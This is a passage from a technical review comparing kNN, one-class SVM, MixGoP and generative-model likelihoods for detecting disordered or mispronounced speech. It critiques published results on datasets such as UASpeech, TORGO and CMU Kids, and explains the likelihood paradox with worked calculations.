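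Sun and colleagues also normalise every vector, dividing it by its length, before measuring distances. On ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from about 99% without this step to 38% with it. Familiar images had longer vectors, so without normalisation they were far from each other too. Choi and colleagues don't say whether they normalised their speech features for kNN. Because the step made such a large difference on images, anyone who repeats the comparison should test kNN with and without it.

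On images, kNN did better on average than a Mahalanobis score with one Gaussian per class, but not on every test set. With one network trained on small photographs, an average of 29.2% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar under kNN and 37.9% under the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score was better on three of the five test sets, with 6.0% of images passing in one of them, but 67.7% and 83.5% passed in the other two. kNN's worst result was 47.8%. On ImageNet, with a network trained to group images of the same class together, the averages were 38.5% for kNN and 63.2% for the Mahalanobis score.

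Sun and colleagues attribute the ImageNet gap to the assumption that each class follows a Gaussian. That explanation applies less well to MixGoP, which models each phoneme with up to 32 Gaussians.

### An early test on audio

Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied the same k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) method to sound. They trained each classifier on a dataset of either English keywords or vocal sounds such as coughs and sneezes. They normalised features from the classifier's last hidden layer and set k to 5 for the keywords and 100 for the vocal sounds. They then tested whether kNN could detect recordings from seven other datasets, and compared it with the maximum softmax probability and two methods that use the network's gradients, ODIN and GradNorm.

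The table gives the average share of unfamiliar recordings that passed when the threshold passed 95% of familiar ones.

| Familiar data | Network | kNN | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal sounds | MobileNet | 43.9% | 61.8% |
| Vocal sounds | EfficientNet | 16.7% | 16.8% |
| English keywords | MobileNet | 17.0% | 20.0% |
| English keywords | EfficientNet | 19.6% | 32.4% |

kNN had the best average in all four rows, but its lead depended on the network. On vocal sounds, a lead of 18 points with one network almost disappeared with the other.

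None of these tests isolates a change of speakers. The test sets presumably contain many new voices, but they also change the task, the language or the kind of sound, with recordings of acted emotions, Spanish keywords and environmental noise. The test closest to a population shift uses spoken English commands with the keyword model. The commands and the model's familiar keywords are all short English words, although the vocabularies and recordings differ. kNN did much worse on this test than on any other, with an AUROC of 0.841 and 52.3% of the commands passing. On acted emotional speech, its AUROC was 0.993 and 2.6% passed. Bukhsh and Saeed suggest that unfamiliar data is harder to detect when its task resembles that of the familiar data.

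People with dysarthria who read the same sentences as healthy speakers would have even more in common with the reference data, so we can infer little from the high averages about how well kNN detects a population shift.

### A boundary around the reference speech

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, argue that estimating a full density is harder than necessary if the aim is only to detect novelty. Their one-class SVM looks for a region that contains most of the reference data and is otherwise as small as possible. It maps each reference vector $x_i$ to $\Phi(x_i)$ in another space and separates the mapped points from the origin with a flat surface, called a hyperplane. For $n$ reference vectors, it solves

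$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\;\frac12\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i-\rho\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w\cdot\Phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

The hyperplane is the set of points where $w\cdot\Phi(x)=\rho$. A small $w$ and a large $\rho$ push it away from the origin and towards the data, which tightens the region. $\xi_i$ is the amount by which a reference vector falls short of the hyperplane, and the sum penalises these shortfalls.

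The solution never requires computing $\Phi$. It needs only a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two vectors. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called a radial basis function, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\gamma\|x-y\|^2},\qquad \text{score}(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)-\rho$$

A positive score means the sound is inside the boundary. The optimisation sets the weights $\alpha_i$, giving zero to reference vectors well inside the boundary and the maximum weight to those outside it. The vectors with non-zero weights are the support vectors.

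The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets an upper limit on the share of reference vectors outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that become support vectors. In three small examples by Schölkopf and colleagues, 43% and 47% of the points fell outside when ν was 0.5, and 3% did when ν was 0.1. As ν approaches 1, all the weights become equal and the sum turns into a kernel density estimate, so the SVM also gives a likelihood score.

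scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM* includes an example with five reference points in one dimension, ν = 0.5 and γ = 1. The documentation gives the scores before subtraction of $\rho$, and the weights below reproduce them.

| Reference point | Weight | Score before subtracting ρ | Score after subtracting ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7798 | −0.275 | Outside |
| 0.44 | 0.5 | 2.0547 | 0 | On the boundary |
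| 0.45 | 0 | 2.0556 | 0.001 | Inside |
| 0.46 | 0 | 2.0561 | 0.001 | Inside |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7332 | −0.322 | Outside |

The two rejected points have most of the weight, and the two innermost points have none. Sounds at the dense core therefore hardly affect the score, so an SVM with ν = 0.5 is a poor guide to where healthy speech is most common.

The example also shows why an SVM with a narrow kernel can't separate severe distortion from very severe distortion. A new point at 3 scores −2.04 and one at 6 scores −2.05, although the first is 2 away from the nearest reference point and the second is 5 away. The kernel is almost zero for both, so all sufficiently strange sounds get nearly the same score. kNN distances, by contrast, keep growing as sounds get farther from the reference points.

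### How the detectors performed on speech

Choi and colleagues trained a single linear layer on the reference speech as the phoneme classifier and derived four scores from it (GMM-GoP, NN-GoP, DNN-GoP and MaxLogit). They ran the SVM in two forms, one model for all phonemes and one per phoneme, both with a Gaussian kernel and scikit-learn's default settings. Others had already used one-class SVMs on disordered and non-native speech, but Choi and colleagues describe the use of kNN on such speech as new.

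The table gives the absolute value of tau between each score and the human labels, using that score's best layer. The last column shows the best of the four classifier scores in each row.

| Dataset | Features | MixGoP | kNN | SVM, all phonemes | SVM, per phoneme | Best classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UASpeech | WavLM | 0.623 | 0.606 | 0.537 | 0.327 | 0.568 |
| UASpeech | XLS-R | 0.602 | 0.559 | 0.354 | 0.247 | 0.553 |
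| TORGO | WavLM | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.671 | 0.621 | 0.682 |
| TORGO | XLS-R | 0.713 | 0.704 | 0.586 | 0.536 | 0.677 |
| SSNCE | WavLM | 0.553 | 0.523 | 0.358 | 0.234 | 0.547 |
| SSNCE | XLS-R | 0.541 | 0.503 | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.544 |
| speechocean762 | WavLM | 0.539 | 0.432 | 0.395 | 0.173 | 0.535 |
| speechocean762 | XLS-R | 0.499 | 0.443 | 0.312 | 0.157 | 0.536 |
| L2-ARCTIC | WavLM | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.082 | 0.078 | 0.269 |
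| L2-ARCTIC | XLS-R | 0.152 | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.067 | 0.312 |

MixGoP beat kNN on four of the five datasets with both speech models. With WavLM, its lead was 0.004 on TORGO and 0.107 on speechocean762. On L2-ARCTIC, kNN was slightly ahead, but both methods were far behind NN-GoP.

The results for the SVMs are harder to interpret. Like entropy, the SVM for all phonemes does not use information about which phoneme the speaker was meant to say, so it can miss a clear but wrong sound. Schölkopf and colleagues had the same problem when they used their method to find mislabelled handwritten digits. They added ten inputs that encoded each digit's label, because otherwise the method could not detect a well-written 3 labelled as 8.

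The single SVM did better than separate models for each phoneme in nine of the ten rows, even though separate models should solve this problem. On TORGO, it reached 0.671 with WavLM, close to the best classifier score. Speech from people with severe dysarthria might be so unlike any healthy speech that the intended phoneme hardly matters for ranking these speakers. The intended phoneme does matter for detecting learners' substitutions, and the single SVM reached only 0.082 and 0.037 on that task in L2-ARCTIC.

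The default settings may also have hurt the SVMs, especially those fitted to a single phoneme. The default ν is 0.5, which allows up to half of the healthy reference speech to fall outside the boundary. The default γ is 1 divided by the product of the number of dimensions and the variance of all the entries in the data. That variance includes differences between the dimensions' averages, which don't reflect how much the speech varies.

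Suppose the features for one phoneme have a variance of 1 within each dimension, and the means of the dimensions have a variance of 9. The total variance is 10, so γ is a tenth of what the within-dimension variance alone would give. The kernel between two typical reference segments is then $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82, instead of $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. When kernel values are all close to 1, the kernel is nearly $1-\gamma\|x-y\|^2$, and ranking sounds by the SVM's score is almost the same as ranking them by Euclidean distance from one weighted centre. The SVM would then have the same weakness as a single Gaussian when a phoneme has several variants. The problem is likely to be worse with one model per phoneme, because each phoneme varies less than speech as a whole.

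A second problem arises when phoneme scores are combined. In scikit-learn's example, the weights add up to 2.5, which is ν times the number of reference points. By the same rule, with ν at 0.5, the weights would add up to 500 for a phoneme with 1,000 reference segments and 25 for one with 50. If Choi and colleagues averaged these scores without rescaling them, common phonemes could count about twenty times as much as rare ones. A single SVM for all phonemes doesn't have this problem.

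Other studies also found that one-class SVMs did worse than kNN. In Bukhsh and Saeed's test on vocal sounds, an SVM with ν = 0.25 had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.924 for kNN. On images, Sun and colleagues report 0.652 for the SVM and 0.979 for kNN. So kNN is the better choice if there is no labelled data for tuning, but these comparisons don't show how well a tuned SVM would do on dysarthric speech.

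### Why likelihood fails on older features

kNN did not always collapse on MFCCs as MixGoP did.

| Dataset, MFCC features | MixGoP | kNN | GMM-GoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UASpeech | 0.182 | 0.418 | 0.428 |
| TORGO | 0.282 | 0.347 | 0.406 |
| SSNCE | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.265 |
| speechocean762 | 0.126 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| L2-ARCTIC | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.136 |

On UASpeech, kNN nearly matches the classifier even though it also relies on distances between MFCCs. The uninformative distances that Choi and colleagues blame therefore can't fully explain the results, and something specific to MixGoP must have gone wrong.

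The two methods weight the features differently. The first MFCC follows overall loudness and usually varies far more than the others. Suppose its standard deviation is 100 and another coefficient's is 5. If a new sound differs by 100 in the first and 10 in the other, the first adds 10,000 to the squared Euclidean distance and the other adds only 100, so loudness dominates. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides these by the variances, giving 1 and 4, so the smaller coefficient matters more. kNN may therefore have ranked UASpeech's speakers largely by loudness and the broad shape of the spectrum. Both can reflect weak articulation, but they also depend on the microphone and the recording level.

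If MixGoP used full covariances, the shortage of data would make this reweighting extreme, and having almost enough data to estimate a covariance could be worse than having far too little. With 20-dimensional MFCCs, a component with 16 segments may lack data in as few as five directions, which would then dominate the distance. With 1,024 dimensions, the directions without data make up almost the whole space, so the score would stay close to an ordinary distance.

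Refitting MixGoP on MFCCs with diagonal covariances, or with four components, would test this. If tau recovered, the fitting would be at fault, not the features. kNN avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate covariances, but its tau on SSNCE is 0.045, so plain distance between MFCCs isn't reliable either.

### Whether likelihood helps more when the shift is larger

MixGoP tended to do well on dysarthric speech and NN-GoP on learners' speech. Choi and colleagues suspect this is because the shift is larger in the dysarthric sets. To help test that explanation, the table gives results for each score with the better of the two speech models.

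| Dataset | Reference and test speakers | MixGoP minus best classifier | kNN minus best classifier | MixGoP minus kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UASpeech | Different populations | +0.055 | +0.038 | +0.017 |
| TORGO | Different populations | +0.031 | +0.022 | +0.009 |
| SSNCE | Different populations | +0.006 | −0.024 | +0.030 |
| speechocean762 | Same population | +0.003 | −0.093 | +0.096 |
| L2-ARCTIC | Same population | −0.130 | −0.123 | −0.007 |

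MixGoP's performance relative to the classifiers follows the predicted order. It outperforms them on all three dysarthric sets, performs about the same on speechocean762 and does clearly worse on L2-ARCTIC.

The SSNCE results fit this explanation poorly. Its healthy and dysarthric speakers come from different populations, as in the two English sets, yet MixGoP led by only 0.006 with WavLM and trailed MaxLogit by 0.003 with XLS-R. If a larger shift makes an accurate likelihood more important, MixGoP's lead over the cruder kNN estimate should also be largest on dysarthric speech, but it was largest on speechocean762. That dataset has 250 speakers, both children and adults, so the nearest 10% of segments might include many from speakers unlike the one being scored. Varying k would show whether the 10% rule caused the gap.

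L2-ARCTIC shouldn't carry much weight in this argument, because its labels are of a different kind. They mark each phoneme as correct or mispronounced, so there is no utterance average and no scale of severity. A score without ties can't reach a tie-corrected tau of 1 against such labels. If a share $p$ of the phonemes is mispronounced, then for many phonemes

$$\tau\approx\sqrt{2p(1-p)}\,(2\cdot\text{AUROC}-1)$$

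If one phoneme in ten were mispronounced, perfect detection would give a tau of only 0.42. MixGoP's 0.182 would then correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71, and GMM-GoP's 0.243 to about 0.79. The classifier is still better, but MixGoP's result is not as weak as comparing 0.182 with TORGO's 0.713 suggests.

NN-GoP may also have benefited from the way tau handles ties. NN-GoP gives a score of exactly zero to every phoneme that the classifier ranks first, so many phonemes are tied. For example, a score with only two values might flag 60 of 100 mispronounced phonemes and 90 of 900 correct ones. Its AUROC would be 0.75 and its tie-corrected tau 0.42. Breaking all the score's ties at random would leave the expected AUROC at 0.75 but cut tau to about 0.21. Choi and colleagues don't say which version of tau they used. If it corrects for ties, some of NN-GoP's lead over GMM-GoP (0.312 against 0.243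 with XLS-R) could come from the correction, and AUROC would be a fairer measure for this dataset.

Recording conditions may also explain the pattern on dysarthric speech. Both detectors beat the classifiers on UASpeech and TORGO, the two datasets in which Schu and colleagues found that healthy and dysarthric recordings differed in noise. That difference alone wouldn't rank dysarthric speakers by severity. But if noise also varied with severity among dysarthric speakers, distance scores would respond to it, while a classifier could partly ignore it. The test on pauses suggested earlier would show how much of the ranking the noise can reproduce.

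The five datasets differ in language, utterance length, number of speakers, alignment and labels as well as in the size of the shift, which Choi and colleagues didn't measure. Their explanation is plausible for UASpeech and TORGO but is untested. A better test would hold out healthy speakers, measure how far each group of target speakers is from them, and check whether likelihood helps more for the groups that are further away.

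### How much the margins mean

The margin between MixGoP and kNN on TORGO is too small to choose between them. With WavLM, MixGoP leads by 0.004 in tau. If TORGO's eight dysarthric speakers contributed equally to the 413 test recordings, reversing the order of about 135 pairs of recordings would change tau by that much. A single mildly dysarthric speaker's recordings would appear in about 16,000 relevant pairs, so a slight change in their ranking could erase the lead.

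MixGoP also received more tuning than the other methods. Choi and colleagues tested different numbers of components and reference segments on the test data, but they report no similar search over k, ν or γ. On TORGO with XLS-R, MixGoP scored 0.704 with four components and 0.713 with 32, while kNN scored 0.704, so MixGoP's lead there could come entirely from the choice of settings. Its advantage is more convincing on UASpeech, SSNCE and speechocean762, where it stayed ahead of kNN with every number of components and segments tested.

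Picking the best layer on the test data may help some methods more than others, because a score whose results vary more from layer to layer has more to gain. Because the sign of tau is removed, some of the weakest results could come from a layer that ranked speakers in the wrong direction.

The classifiers in the comparison aren't the strongest available. MixGoP leads narrowly on SSNCE and speechocean762, but it might not outperform a score that takes its phone boundaries from the scoring network itself. Cao and colleagues found that such a score did better than conventional GoP with every acoustic model they used. Better boundaries could also help MixGoP and kNN, and Yeo and colleagues noted in 2026 that time-aligned phone annotations are difficult to obtain for dysarthric speech.

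The largest omission is a false-alarm rate on the dysarthric sets, which would require the held-out healthy speakers discussed earlier. Measuring false alarms on the reference recordings instead would make kNN look especially good, because each segment would match itself at distance zero and other segments from the same speaker would be close by.

Repeating the comparison would take little compute, because the experiments by Choi and colleagues ran in less than a day on a 64-processor machine once the features were ready. A repeat could hold out healthy speakers, choose the layer and every method's settings on separate speakers, and report AUROC alongside tau. Until someone does this, kNN is a reasonable first detector for dysarthric speech, because it came close to MixGoP there and has fewer parts that can fail. As Bukhsh and Saeed point out, it also lets a person listen to the reference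 recordings closest to a flagged one, which could help a clinician judge whether the speech or the room caused the flag.

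## When generative speech models give wrong pronunciations a high likelihood

MixGoP and kNN use features from another network to measure how densely healthy speech surrounds a new sound. A speech synthesis model learns what speech sounds like for a given text, and some of these models can run backwards to compute the density of an existing recording directly. They also train on far more speech than any clinical dataset contains, but that doesn't guarantee that their likelihoods are a good guide to unusual speech. Likelihoods from generative image models proved less reliable for unusual images than researchers had expected.

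### The likelihood paradox

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative image model, on one collection of pictures and computed the likelihood of pictures from another. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of values in a picture, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

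| Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both rows, the unfamiliar pictures have the higher likelihood, which researchers call the likelihood paradox. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore gave a typical picture of a house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical picture of an animal or vehicle.

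Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders (VAEs), had the same problem as Glow. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models didn't help, and stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because the gap was there throughout. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher likelihood. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits. These models date from 2018, but Ding, Aleksandraus and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found the same reversal between CIFAR-10 and house numbers with a diffusion model, a newer and more accurate type.

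Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. If the familiar and unfamiliar data have the same mean, the difference in their average log likelihood is approximately

$$\mathbb E_{\text{unfamiliar}}[\log p]-\mathbb E_{\text{familiar}}[\log p]\approx\frac12\,\text{Tr}\left[H\,(\Sigma_{\text{unfamiliar}}-\Sigma_{\text{familiar}})\right]$$

where $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the model's log density at the mean. Near a peak, the log density curves downwards, so $H$ is negative. If the unfamiliar data also vary less, the difference in brackets is negative too, and the product is positive. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less in all three colour channels. When the researchers moved the pixels of either dataset closer to mid-grey, its likelihood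 rose. They admit that the formula is crude, because it is accurate only close to the mean.

Other explanations concern the properties of a picture that dominate its likelihood. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed "background statistics", such as the number of zero-valued pixels around a handwritten digit. Ding and colleagues report that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) pointed to low-level features, and add that pictures with similar colours, brightness and texture lie close together whatever they show. The hum of the room or the pitch of the voice could similarly dominate the likelihood of a recording.

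### The densest point is one that never occurs

The variance effect is extreme in high dimensions. For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the log density is −919 at the centre and falls by half the squared distance from it. A random sample has a squared length of about 1,000, so its log density is about −1,419. The density is therefore about e^500 times higher at the centre, but a random sample has less than a one in 10^20 chance of falling within a distance of 25 of it.

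This happens because volume grows rapidly with radius. A thin shell at radius 20 has 2^999 times the volume of an equally thin shell at radius 10. Density falls with radius, but volume grows faster than density falls until the radius reaches about 31.6, so nearly all samples lie close to that radius. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) call the region where samples fall the typical set, and they suspect that the difference between this region and the densest one causes the paradox.

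Suppose the unfamiliar sounds have the same mean as the familiar ones but a variance of 0.9 in each dimension instead of 1, so their standard deviation is about 5% smaller. Their average log density is −919 − 450, or −1,369, which is 50 higher than for familiar sounds. Within each group, log densities have a standard deviation of only 20 to 22. If we pick one sound at random from each group, the unfamiliar one therefore has the higher likelihood about 95% of the time, so a detector that flags low likelihoods has an AUROC of about 0.05.

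Slurred speech could plausibly produce this pattern, because vowels that drift towards one another vary less than clear ones. MixGoP can also give wrong pronunciations a high likelihood, because a sound at the exact centre of a component gets the best possible score for that component, although healthy sounds lie far from the centre in its high-dimensional feature space.

### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

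Suppose a model of healthy speech gives vowels lasting 50 milliseconds a density of 0.006 per millisecond and vowels lasting 200 milliseconds a density of 0.002. The short vowel looks three times as typical. Using the natural logarithm of the duration instead loses no information, but it changes the densities to 0.3 and 0.4, so the long vowel looks more typical.

The change-of-variables formula explains the reversal. If an invertible function $f$ turns $x$ into new coordinates, then

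$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x))=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{\left|\det \partial f/\partial x\right|}$$

The denominator measures how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. The slope of the logarithm is $1/x$, so here the formula multiplies each density by the duration.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under weak conditions, some invertible function gives the familiar data a density of 1 everywhere, so density can't tell points apart. Other invertible functions can put the points in almost any order of density, including the exact reverse of the original. Even a perfect model fitted with unlimited data has this problem, because it doesn't come from estimation errors. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes a change of variables after which the unusual events no longer fall in any low-density region, so a search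 for low density would miss them.

Multiplying every feature vector by the same invertible matrix shifts all log densities equally, so their ranking stays the same. Nonlinear changes, such as taking the logarithm of a spectrum or passing from one layer of a speech model to the next, can alter the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density detector relies on unstated assumptions about what counts as unusual, and they recommend building that knowledge into the method explicitly. On this view, the choice of WavLM layer is one of the assumptions behind MixGoP.

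### How a continuous flow computes a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible function that turns random noise into data. A continuous normalizing flow (CNF) does this gradually. A neural network supplies a velocity field $v(x,t)$, which gives a speed and direction for every point $x$ at every time $t$ from 0 to 1. A point starts as Gaussian noise at $t=0$, moves with that velocity, and becomes data at $t=1$. To score a recording, one follows its path back to the noise.

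The density changes along the way as neighbouring points spread out or bunch together. With $p_0$ for the density of the noise and $p_1$ for that of the data,

$$\log p_1(x(1))=\log p_0(x(0))-\int_0^1\text{Tr}\,J(t)\,dt$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity with respect to the position. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the rate at which a small cloud of points expands. In one dimension, for example, a velocity of $0.693\,x$ doubles every point's distance from zero by $t=1$. The trace is 0.693 throughout, so the log density falls by 0.693 and the density halves.

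Computing the trace of the Jacobian $J$ exactly requires a separate derivative calculation for each dimension. Hutchinson's estimator avoids this by drawing a random vector $\epsilon$ and computing $\epsilon^\top J\epsilon$, which equals the trace on average. For example, the matrix with rows (0.3, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.2) has trace 0.5. The vector (1, 1) gives 1.1 and the vector (1, −1) gives −0.1, which average to 0.5. The off-diagonal entries cancel because they are added once and subtracted once. Fewer than ten random vectors are usually enough.

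Modern CNFs learn their velocity field by flow matching. Each training step pairs a random noise vector $x_0$ with a real example $x_1$, picks a point on the straight line between them, and adjusts the network so that the velocity it predicts there is closer to $x_1-x_0$. Many of these lines pass near any point, so the network learns their average velocity. The path of a recording can therefore bend even if the speech is familiar.

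### F5-TTS on the speech of 78 children

*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a continuous normalizing flow can find mispronounced phonemes. The researchers used F5-TTS, a public speech synthesis model trained with flow matching on roughly 100,000 hours of speech, without adapting it to the task. F5-TTS generates a masked stretch of a mel spectrogram from the text and the surrounding speech. The test recordings came from CMU Kids, which contains 5,180 utterances by 78 children aged 6 to 11, with phonetic annotations of the utterances that contain errors. The researchers scored each phoneme in four steps.

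1. A forced aligner supplies the phoneme's boundaries.
2. The network receives the expected text and the rest of the utterance, with a mask in place of the phoneme. Without the mask, the network could copy the sound from its input and ignore the text.
3. The flow runs backwards from the recording to the noise in 32 steps.
4. A score summarises the part of the path that belongs to the phoneme's frames.

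The last step needs a correction because all the frames of an utterance move together, and the movement of neighbouring frames would distort the phoneme's density. Cao and colleagues keep the path unchanged but set the neighbours' velocities to zero when they calculate the likelihood, so the trace covers only the phoneme's own dimensions. The result isn't a properly normalised density, which makes likelihoods from different contexts hard to compare. They therefore also run the flow with an empty text and take the difference between the two scores. The child's voice and the room affect both runs, so much of their influence should cancel.

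The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from mispronounced phonemes.

| Score | What it measures | Alone | Relative to empty text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Log density from the formula above, divided by the number of frames | 0.641 | 0.668 |
| Noise density | Density of the noise at the end of the backward path | 0.545 | 0.596 |
| Radius | Whether that noise is as far from the centre as Gaussian noise should be | 0.578 | 0.391 |
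| Path length | Straight-line distance divided by the length of the path | 0.525 | 0.701 |
| Cosine | How closely the path keeps to the straight line | 0.516 | 0.738 |
| Codec score | Score from an earlier speech synthesis method | 0.492 | 0.765 |
| Older GoP | Score from a recogniser with Gaussian mixtures | – | 0.723 |
| Segmentation-free GoP | Score from a recogniser, without fixed boundaries | – | 0.915 |

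The likelihood was usually higher for correct phonemes than for mispronounced ones, but the AUROC was only 0.641, so the mispronounced phoneme has the higher likelihood in about 36% of random pairs. That is often enough to make the score a poor detector, but far less often than in the image experiments, where the ranking was almost completely reversed.

The straightness of the path did better, but only when compared with a second run using empty text. The cosine score alone was 0.516, close to guessing, while the score relative to the second run reached 0.738, slightly above the older GoP score. One possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that a path's curvature depends mostly on the phoneme and its surroundings, and the comparison removes that influence.

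The relative radius score did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.391. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.609, but nobody could know to do so without labelled errors. The direction of the relative likelihood also needs care. The paper's formula subtracts the score with the expected text from the score with the empty text, so the result should be higher for worse pronunciations. Anyone who reimplements these scores should check their direction on a few labelled examples.

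None of the F5-TTS scores came close to the 0.915 of segmentation-free GoP. Their reliance on an external aligner might account for part of the gap, but recogniser scores with an external aligner still had AUROCs above 0.82 in the 2025 experiments by Cao, Fan and colleagues on children of the same ages. A synthesis model therefore seems to be a weaker judge of pronunciation than a recogniser, even when both have imperfect boundaries. The 95% confidence figures in the 2026 paper are all below 0.007, but if they were calculated as if each phoneme were independent, they understate the uncertainty from having only 78 children.

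### One vowel and a hypothesis

Cao and colleagues illustrate the paradox with the vowel in "cat", plotting the trace along the paths of a correct pronunciation, a mispronunciation and pure noise. The mispronounced vowel has a higher likelihood than the correct one, and only the noise stands out clearly. The cosine plot ranks the two vowels correctly because the correct one's path stays closer to a straight line. This single example shows that the paradox can occur in speech, but the AUROC is a better guide to how often it does.

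The researchers suggest that the structure of speech is the cause. A phoneme's spectrogram contains many numbers, but in real speech they can't all vary freely, because each frame has to fit its neighbours and the speaker's voice. Plausible sounds therefore lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. Most of the compression along the path would then push noise onto that surface, and little of it would depend on whether the phoneme is correct.

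A rough calculation shows how this could hide a pronunciation error. Suppose a phoneme has 1,000 values and the flow shrinks 900 directions to a hundredth of their original spread. Each of those directions adds log 100, or 4.6, to the log density, for a total of about 4,145. If a slightly different voice or room changes that total by 1%, the log density changes by 41. A pronunciation error would have to lie nine standard deviations from the mean in one direction to change the log density by as much.

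The measurements are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it. Cao and colleagues didn't estimate the number of dimensions in which speech varies or check whether the likelihood works better where that number is higher. They do report that neighbouring frames pulled against each other midway along the path, which fits the idea that the model keeps the frames coherent, but that comes from the same "cat" example.

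The experiment also doesn't test whether children's speech is unfamiliar to F5-TTS, because both the correct and the mispronounced phonemes came from children, with no adults for comparison. The method deliberately removes much of the evidence for a population shift by supplying the rest of the child's utterance as context, which is sensible for finding mispronunciations. Measuring the shift itself would require adults and children reading the same sentences, and a likelihood computed without a sample of the speaker's voice.

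### What a likelihood ratio gives up

Comparing two likelihoods is the most common remedy for the paradox. Ren and colleagues train a second model on corrupted copies of the familiar data, in which each value has a fixed chance of being replaced by a random one. The corruption destroys the meaningful structure but preserves much of the background. Their score is

$$\log p_{\text{familiar}}(x)-\log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

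The score cancels out properties that both models capture equally well. It also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of variables divides both densities by the same factor.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, point out that this remedy introduces two extra settings and requires both models to capture the background equally well. They prefer to correct the likelihood for the complexity of the input, which requires no second model. The remedy's corruption procedure also assumes discrete values, such as pixel intensities or the letters of a genetic sequence, so using it for speech would require choosing a suitable corruption for continuous spectrograms.

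The ratio that Cao and colleagues tried on speech has a different denominator, the likelihood with an empty text. If that run represents an average over all possible texts, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(\text{sound}\mid\text{text},\text{context})}{p(\text{sound}\mid\text{context})}=\frac{p(\text{text}\mid\text{sound},\text{context})}{p(\text{text}\mid\text{context})}$$

The right-hand side is a posterior divided by a prior, as in DNN-GoP. It measures how much more probable the sound makes the expected text. A strange sound that fits every text equally badly has a ratio near 1, so the ratio, like a classifier's softmax, fails to detect that the sound is strange. Dividing by the empty-text likelihood therefore suits the search for wrong phonemes, but it gives up the sensitivity to strange sounds that made likelihood attractive for unfamiliar speakers. A denominator from a model of many kinds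 of speakers, healthy and not, would suit unfamiliar speakers better.

### Testing for typicality

The other classic remedy is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. In their 2019 test, Nalisnick and colleagues average the log likelihood over a batch of inputs and flag the batch if this average is too far above or below the training data's average. They set the limit by repeatedly drawing batches from familiar data that the model hasn't trained on.

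In the 1,000-dimensional example, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would flag about 62% of the unfamiliar sounds with a variance of 0.9. It would flag nearly all batches of ten such sounds if the sounds were independent. But if half the dimensions had a variance of 1.1 and the other half 0.9, the average log density would again be −1,419, and the test would do no better than chance, however large the batch. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test fails in this way when the unfamiliar data's typical set lies within the model's. They also found that the test's success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

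The radius score in the F5-TTS experiment is similar to this test because it checks whether the noise lies at the distance where Gaussian samples fall. Used alone, it scored 0.578, compared with 0.545 for the plain noise density. The gain is small, but the experiment scored one phoneme at a time, so the method could not benefit from batches. Averaging over a whole utterance or speaker would be fairer.

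Work on VAEs has developed both remedies further. Havtorn (2024), in *Uncertainty and the Medical Interview*, presents a likelihood ratio for VAEs that reduces the influence of low-level features, and a statistical test that combines a typicality test with one based on the gradient of the likelihood. The thesis tests these detectors on images only. It also trains VAEs on speech and compares their likelihoods and their usefulness for recognising phonemes, but doesn't use them to detect unfamiliar speech. Havtorn notes that few studies had explored out-of-distribution detection for speech, and that mixing two audio recordings gives a realistic new one, so researchers can make part of an utterance unfamiliar by adding another sound. That would help to test a detector's response to noise, but it can't simulate a new group of speakers.

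### Moving the likelihood to learned features

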